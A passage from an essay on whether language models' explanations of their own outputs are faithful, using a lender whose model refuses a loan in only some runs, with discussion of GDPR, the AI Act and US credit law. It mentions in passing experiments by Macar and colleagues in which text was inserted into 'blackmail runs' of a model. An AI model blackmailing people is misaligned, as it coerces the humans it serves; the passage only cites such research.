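For Ana, the dispute about the word matters less than whether the guess is right. But the same temperature applies to every draw in a run, so even from a correct guess she could learn only roughly how much chance affected the text as a whole, not whether it decided her refusal. To establish that, the model would also have to identify the decisive token and compare its probability with those of the alternatives.

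### Self-explanations as predictions

The best defence of self-explanations is that they can be useful even when they leave out part of how an output was produced. In a simulatability test, a person or another model reads an explanation and predicts what the system will do with related inputs. The explanation has value if it makes those predictions more accurate. This fits Zerilli's view that an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals is good enough if it predicts behaviour.

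Sampling complicates the test. Suppose the model tells Ana, "I refused because you didn't say the cabinet was yours," and someone who has seen only her exchange has to predict how the model will respond to other cabinet messages. As before, 40% of these messages say that the user owns the cabinet, 50% don't say who owns it, and 10% mention a colleague's office. The model refuses 5%, 30% and 80% of these groups, respectively.

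| How the person predicts | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| The model will refuse everyone, as it refused Ana | 25% |
| The model will refuse unless the user owns the cabinet, as it told Ana | 61% |
| The model will help everyone | 75% |
| The model will refuse only if the message mentions a colleague's office | 81% |

The explanation raises the score from 25% to 61%, because ownership does matter. But someone who dismissed the refusal as a fluke and expected help every time would score higher. The explanation includes the right consideration but not the odds, so the reader mistakes a minority outcome for the usual one. If the model had added that such messages usually get help, the reader could have made the best predictions in the table.

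Studies of whether models can predict their own behaviour give mixed results. In his review of this work, Lindsey reports that Laine and colleagues found several models, including GPT-4, fairly good at predicting their outputs in hypothetical situations. But when two rules applied equally well to a case, the models did only slightly better than chance at predicting which one they would follow. This second task is closer to asking for a reason, because the model must say what will guide its answer as well as what the answer will be.

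Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that they predicted it better than other models with similar training did. This might suggest that a model has inside information about itself. Song, Hu and Mahowald argue instead that models are better at predicting similar models, and that a model is most similar to itself. They found no advantage beyond what this similarity explains.

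Plunkett and colleagues found more favourable evidence. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make decisions by weighing several attributes, using randomly chosen weights. A model choosing between flats, for example, might have to count rent twice as heavily as distance. The models could then report the weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training made the reports more accurate. Since the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from what people usually care about.

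As Singh and colleagues note, such reports may come from a model's stored knowledge about itself rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens. Similarly, a person who knows he is stingy can predict and partly explain what he buys without remembering what he was thinking in the shop. This kind of knowledge would help explain the general pattern of a model's behaviour. But it would be the same in all 100 filing-cabinet runs, so it can't explain why the model refused in some runs and not in others.

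### Living up to a stated reason

People also give false accounts of their own choices. In experiments on choice blindness, participants said which of two faces they found more attractive. The experimenter then secretly switched the photographs and asked the participants to justify their choice. Most didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for picking a face they had not picked. Some philosophers take this as evidence that human decisions are as opaque as those of machines.

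Peters replies that what people do next also matters. When the same participants later saw the two faces again, they tended to choose the one they had given reasons for rather than the one they had originally picked. In another study, researchers misled people about how they had rated a political statement. Many accepted and defended the false rating, and the change in attitude was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons. Their reasons were false at first but became a better guide to what they thought afterwards.

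This supports his view that giving a reason is partly a commitment, like the rule the shop clerk announced. Other people help enforce the commitment. If a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone equally inexperienced, her colleagues will criticize her for inconsistency rather than just conclude that experience sometimes matters to her and sometimes doesn't.

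An AI explanation system does not make the system it explains conform to the explanation. Peters imagines a program that says a risk tool scored a prisoner by age, when the tool had used ethnicity. Because age and ethnicity are correlated, the explanation may predict many scores, but it will stay false until a programmer corrects it. A parole officer who cited age by mistake might try to go by age next time. Peters warns that people may trust machine explanations too much because they expect this kind of self-correction. He concedes that people don't always act on the reasons they give, for example because of weakness of will. He also acknowledges that he knew of no study comparing how well the two kinds of explanation predict behaviour.

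His argument assumes that one system decides and another explains. With a language model, the same network does both, and the stated reason stays in the text that the network reads as it continues. So the reason could influence what the model does next, at least within the conversation.

Experiments with planted text give some evidence that text in the context constrains a model's later answers. In one version of their test, Wang and colleagues inserted an entire earlier answer that the model had never given, such as one praising blockbuster games, and then asked for a final choice. Their figures imply that Claude Opus 4.5 moved back towards its usual preference in only about a third of cases. In the rest, it kept to the inserted answer, even though its usual preference had survived seven rewordings. This looks a lot like the people who defended the wrong photograph. But the handwritten sentences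 that Macar and colleagues inserted into the blackmail runs had little effect, so text in the context doesn't always constrain a model.

The planted answers also contained a choice and reasons for it, so the model may have stayed consistent with the choice without using the reasons. An engineer could test this by following the filing-cabinet refusal with a request about a locked phone. Suppose the model refuses the phone request 40% of the time in a fresh conversation and 70% of the time after a refusal that cited other people's files. If it also refuses 70% of the time after a refusal with no stated reason, the reason added nothing. If it refuses only 45% of the time without a stated reason, the reason probably carried over to the new case, as a commitment should.

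Any such influence normally ends with the conversation, unless the company stores the reason and includes it in later prompts. A company could do that, much as courts keep records of their judgments, and it would make the model more consistent. But if every later run followed the first answer on record, the model would have a 30% chance of refusing all users who sent Ana's message and a 70% chance of helping them all. The stated reason would then help explain the later users' answers, but the first answer would still have depended on chance.

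## What people affected by automated decisions can be told

Suppose a lender uses a language model to decide on loan applications. Nadia, who earns €2,000 a month, applies for a loan and the model refuses. The lender's notice to her gives the reason as "income too low". An engineer later runs her application 100 times with the same settings, and the model refuses 70 times and approves 30 times. Her income was the same in every run, so it can't explain why the model refused in some runs and approved in others.

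### Whether low income was the reason

To find out whether her income mattered, the engineer can change it, leave the rest of the application alone, and run the model 100 more times at each new figure. The results might look like this:

| Monthly income | Refusals in 100 runs | Chance that the model would still have refused Nadia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €2,000 (actual) | 70 | 100% |
| €2,200 | 55 | 36% to 79% |
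| €3,000 | 10 | 0% to 14% |

The ranges in the last column hold for any sampler, as in the filing-cabinet case. Nadia would very probably have got the loan if she had earned €3,000, and in that sense her low income was the reason for the refusal. But an extra €200 a month might not have helped.

Low income makes refusal more likely than approval, so it also passes Sober's test, which doubt about ownership failed in Ana's case. But it can't explain why Nadia was refused a loan if another applicant with an identical application got one.

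The notice would have been the same if the refusal rate had stayed at 70% at every income. In that case, the lender would have told Nadia something true about her finances that had nothing to do with the decision. She can't tell from the notice which situation she is in, or that the same application succeeds 30% of the time. She might spend a year looking for a better-paid job when she could have been approved by applying again the next morning.

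### What the law requires

None of the main legal duties expressly covers a decision that would change if the system were run again, but an applicant could find useful wording in each.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision seriously affects them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit standing insufficient.

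The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the system used, so that she can contest the decision. A mathematical formula or a description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough, and the system's complexity does not remove the duty to explain. The Court added that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

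The table of incomes is information of that kind. But the Court seems to assume that the same data always lead to the same result, and Nadia's unchanged data would have led to a different result 30% of the time.

One passage comes closer to Nadia's situation. Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK information suggesting very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had apparently gone against CK. The Court held that, if so, the company had to explain the difference. Nadia could argue that her lender must likewise explain how the same application can produce both answers. The analogy is imperfect because CK's two results may have come from different calculations, while Nadia's came from the same one. She could argue more simply that the random draw is part of the procedure the lender actually applied.

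The lender might reply that its test results are a trade secret. The judgment would then require the lender to show them to the regulator or a court, which would decide how much Nadia may see.

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act also entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions. It covers decisions based on listed high-risk systems, which the law firm Cobalt notes include systems that assess creditworthiness. It applies even when a person makes the final decision. An honest account of the model's role would presumably include the fact that the lender relied on a single random run.

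Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main requirements for systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027, but it doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. Nadia still may not be able to use Article 86 yet, because the rules that define a high-risk system were postponed. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems in use before the start date, unless their design later changes significantly. If the start date for credit systems is December 2027, which seems the natural reading, the lender's current model could stay outside Article 86 indefinitely.

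The Omnibus lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the postponed requirements address. Those requirements may make systems like the lender's steadier, but they don't entitle Nadia to learn how steady her own result was. A separate draft regulation would also amend the GDPR. It was still before the European Parliament in August 2026, according to *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026).

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give its specific principal reasons, at once or on request. It is not enough to tell applicants that their score was too low. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Income too low" would therefore usually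 be specific enough.

A notice that gives the most common reason for refusal might still be inaccurate. Suppose a model assesses Nadia's loan application 100 times, writing out its reasoning each time, and refuses it in 70 runs. Fifty refusals are based on her income and 20 on how recently she started her job. If the lender put "income too low" on every notice, 20 notices would cite the wrong factor. The duty to be accurate therefore already requires the lender to look at the individual run, but it doesn't require the lender to mention the 30 approvals.

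The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that a lender can't avoid this duty by using an algorithm too complex to explain, or by picking the closest reason on a sample form when the real reason is different. The circulars may no longer be in force, since the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The duty itself comes from the statute and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

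### Whether applicants are owed an explanation

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman 2026) discusses several philosophers who think that a sufficiently reliable system needs no explanation. One of them, Alex London, argues that demanding explanations can harm patients if it leads doctors to use less accurate systems. A lender could make a similar argument for a model that predicts defaults better than its staff do. But random draws also limit a model's accuracy. The lender's model gives the wrong answer about Nadia's loan in at least 30% of runs, whether or not she should get it.

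Buijsman replies that accuracy alone doesn't guarantee good outcomes, because people have to work with the system and correct its mistakes. Applicants help correct mistakes by contesting decisions, and they sometimes accept the facts but dispute the reasoning. Nadia may agree that she earns €2,000 a month but point out that she pays only €300 in rent and can easily afford the repayments. She would not think to make this argument unless she knew that the decision depended on her income.

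Buijsman adds arguments about procedure, which apply even if explanations don't improve outcomes. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to present their interests, to plan within a system of rules and to hold others to account for mistakes. Seth Lazar argues that those who use AI systems to exercise power over people need explanations to make that power legitimate. The refusal notice serves these purposes poorly. For example, if Nadia planned around an income threshold, she would be relying on a rule that the lender doesn't consistently apply.

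Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reject a general right of this kind in *No right to an explanation*. According to MINT's summary of the paper (2025), they accept that explanations sometimes matter but argue that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Nadia's case gives them some support. She mainly wants a loan, or at least a sound decision, and even a perfect account of how the model weighed her income would leave her with a refusal that depended partly on luck. A second look at her application might help her more.

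But a refused loan applicant has to know that her case needs to be reviewed. The lender can find out how often its model would refuse her by running her application several times, even if nobody understands the network. The result would also help her decide whether to contest the refusal. So a duty to tell applicants about unstable results could be justified despite the objections to a general right.

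Buijsman also does not call for banning systems that nobody can explain. He concedes that if such a system leads to better results despite the difficulties, one cannot argue against it on the basis of outcomes. But he thinks the final decision has to be explainable, so lenders and others should avoid systems that largely make the decision and leave people to check it.

### Arbitrary refusals

Nadia might object that the refusal was arbitrary, however well the lender explained it. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision usually doesn't wrong the person it affects. An employer who turns people down for a silly reason may be foolish, but those people can apply elsewhere. The moral problem arises when many organizations use the same algorithm, or algorithms based on the same data, because one arbitrary quirk can then exclude a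 person from many opportunities.

A random draw looks less harmful than a fixed quirk when several lenders share a model. Suppose five lenders use the same one. If it always refuses Nadia because of something irrelevant in her application, all five will refuse her. If each lender makes its own random draw and the chance of refusal is 70%, the chance that all five refuse her is 0.7^5, or about 17%. Creel and Hellman propose adding randomness to such systems so that the same people aren't rejected everywhere.

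Their argument is about lost opportunities, but Nadia's complaint is that the lender misled her. She made plans assuming that her income had decided the outcome. She would have the same complaint even if four other lenders approved her.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue that organizations should randomize when they use machine learning to allocate scarce resources. Their argument draws on the idea behind fair lotteries. An open lottery among applicants for a training grant could satisfy their recommendation.

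The lender's sampler doesn't give Nadia a fair chance, because a fair chance would depend only on the strength of her claim, and hers also depends on the sampling temperature. Nobody told her there was a lottery. And loans often aren't scarce in the way kidneys or grants are. A lender with enough money can approve everyone likely to repay, so refusing Nadia at random may not help anyone else.

### What a lender could do about it

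One easy remedy is to use the same random seed for every application. If the arithmetic is also repeatable, Nadia's application and any identical one will then get the same answer every time. An auditor can also reproduce the decision and test changes to it with the same random numbers. But her result still depends on which seed the lender chose, and fixing the seed hides this from anyone who checks the decision by running it again, because they will see 100 refusals in 100 runs. A dishonest lender could also try several seeds and keep the one whose results it preferred.

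Another remedy is to run each application several times and follow the majority. The table shows how often this leads to a refusal.

| Chance of refusal in one run | Majority of 5 runs | Majority of 25 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 41% | 31% |
| 55% | 59% | 69% |
| 70% | 84% | 98% |

With 25 runs, chance has almost no effect on Nadia's result, and the notice explains it better. Her income pushes the refusal rate well above half, and a high enough income would have brought it below half and got her the loan. However, she loses most of her 30% chance of approval. The notice also looks the same whether an applicant's refusal rate is 55% or 100%.

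Majority voting can make discrimination worse, too. Suppose the model refuses an application in 45% of runs under one name and 55% under another, a bias like the one in the résumé study. If the lender goes with the majority of 25 runs, the gap in refusal rates grows from 10 percentage points to almost 40. With enough runs, the lender would approve nearly every applicant with the first name and refuse nearly every otherwise identical applicant with the second.

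A lender could instead disclose the refusal rate. A notice might read, "Income too low. Our system refused this application in 70 of 100 runs." Nadia would then know that her case was not clear-cut and have grounds to ask for a review. But she could easily misread the figure as a 70% risk that she won't repay, or as a measure of how strong the case against her is. It is neither, because it also depends on the temperature. The figure is also an estimate, and with 100 runs the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 61% to 79%. She also wouldn't know what caused the rate, so she would still need something like the table of incomes.

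If the lender allows repeat applications, disclosure would also give applicants who keep trying an advantage over those who trust the first answer. Someone who knows about the 30% chance of approval and applies five times has an 83% chance of at least one approval.

The lender could also avoid the problem by using a simpler model. Babic and Cohen recommend interpretable models, such as a short decision tree or a formula that adds up points for income, debts and other factors. Such a formula gives the same answer every time, and anyone can read off how much Nadia's income lowered her score. Babic and Cohen warn that these models are sometimes less accurate, though Buijsman notes that studies have not found a clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. A simple formula can still draw an arbitrary line between two very similar applicants, but everyone can see where the line is.

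Finally, the lender could send unstable cases to a loan officer, such as applications that the model refuses in 20% to 80% of runs. The officer could listen to Nadia and give her reasons. But this wouldn't help an applicant whom the model refuses every time because of an irrelevant detail, since that application would never be sent to an officer. And if the officer really makes the decision, it is no longer fully automated, so Nadia may lose the GDPR right that the Court described. Article 86 was meant to cover such cases, but it may not apply to the lender's model yet.

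People also don't always make good use of an AI system's advice. Buijsman describes a study in which participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% with help from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they mostly kept their own answer when it differed from the system's. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with an AI system's help. Those given an 85% accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those given a 75% accurate one. A loan officer who sees "refused in 70 of 100 runs" might similarly dismiss the figure or simply accept it.

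Buijsman proposes giving the AI system a role further from the decision, so that the person deciding can explain the decision without referring to the system. For example, the lender's model might check payslips and flag missing documents, while the officer decides whether Nadia can afford the loan. This would take more staff time, and another officer might still decide differently. But Nadia could tell the officer that her rent is low, and if the officer still refused, she could ask why her low rent wasn't enough.
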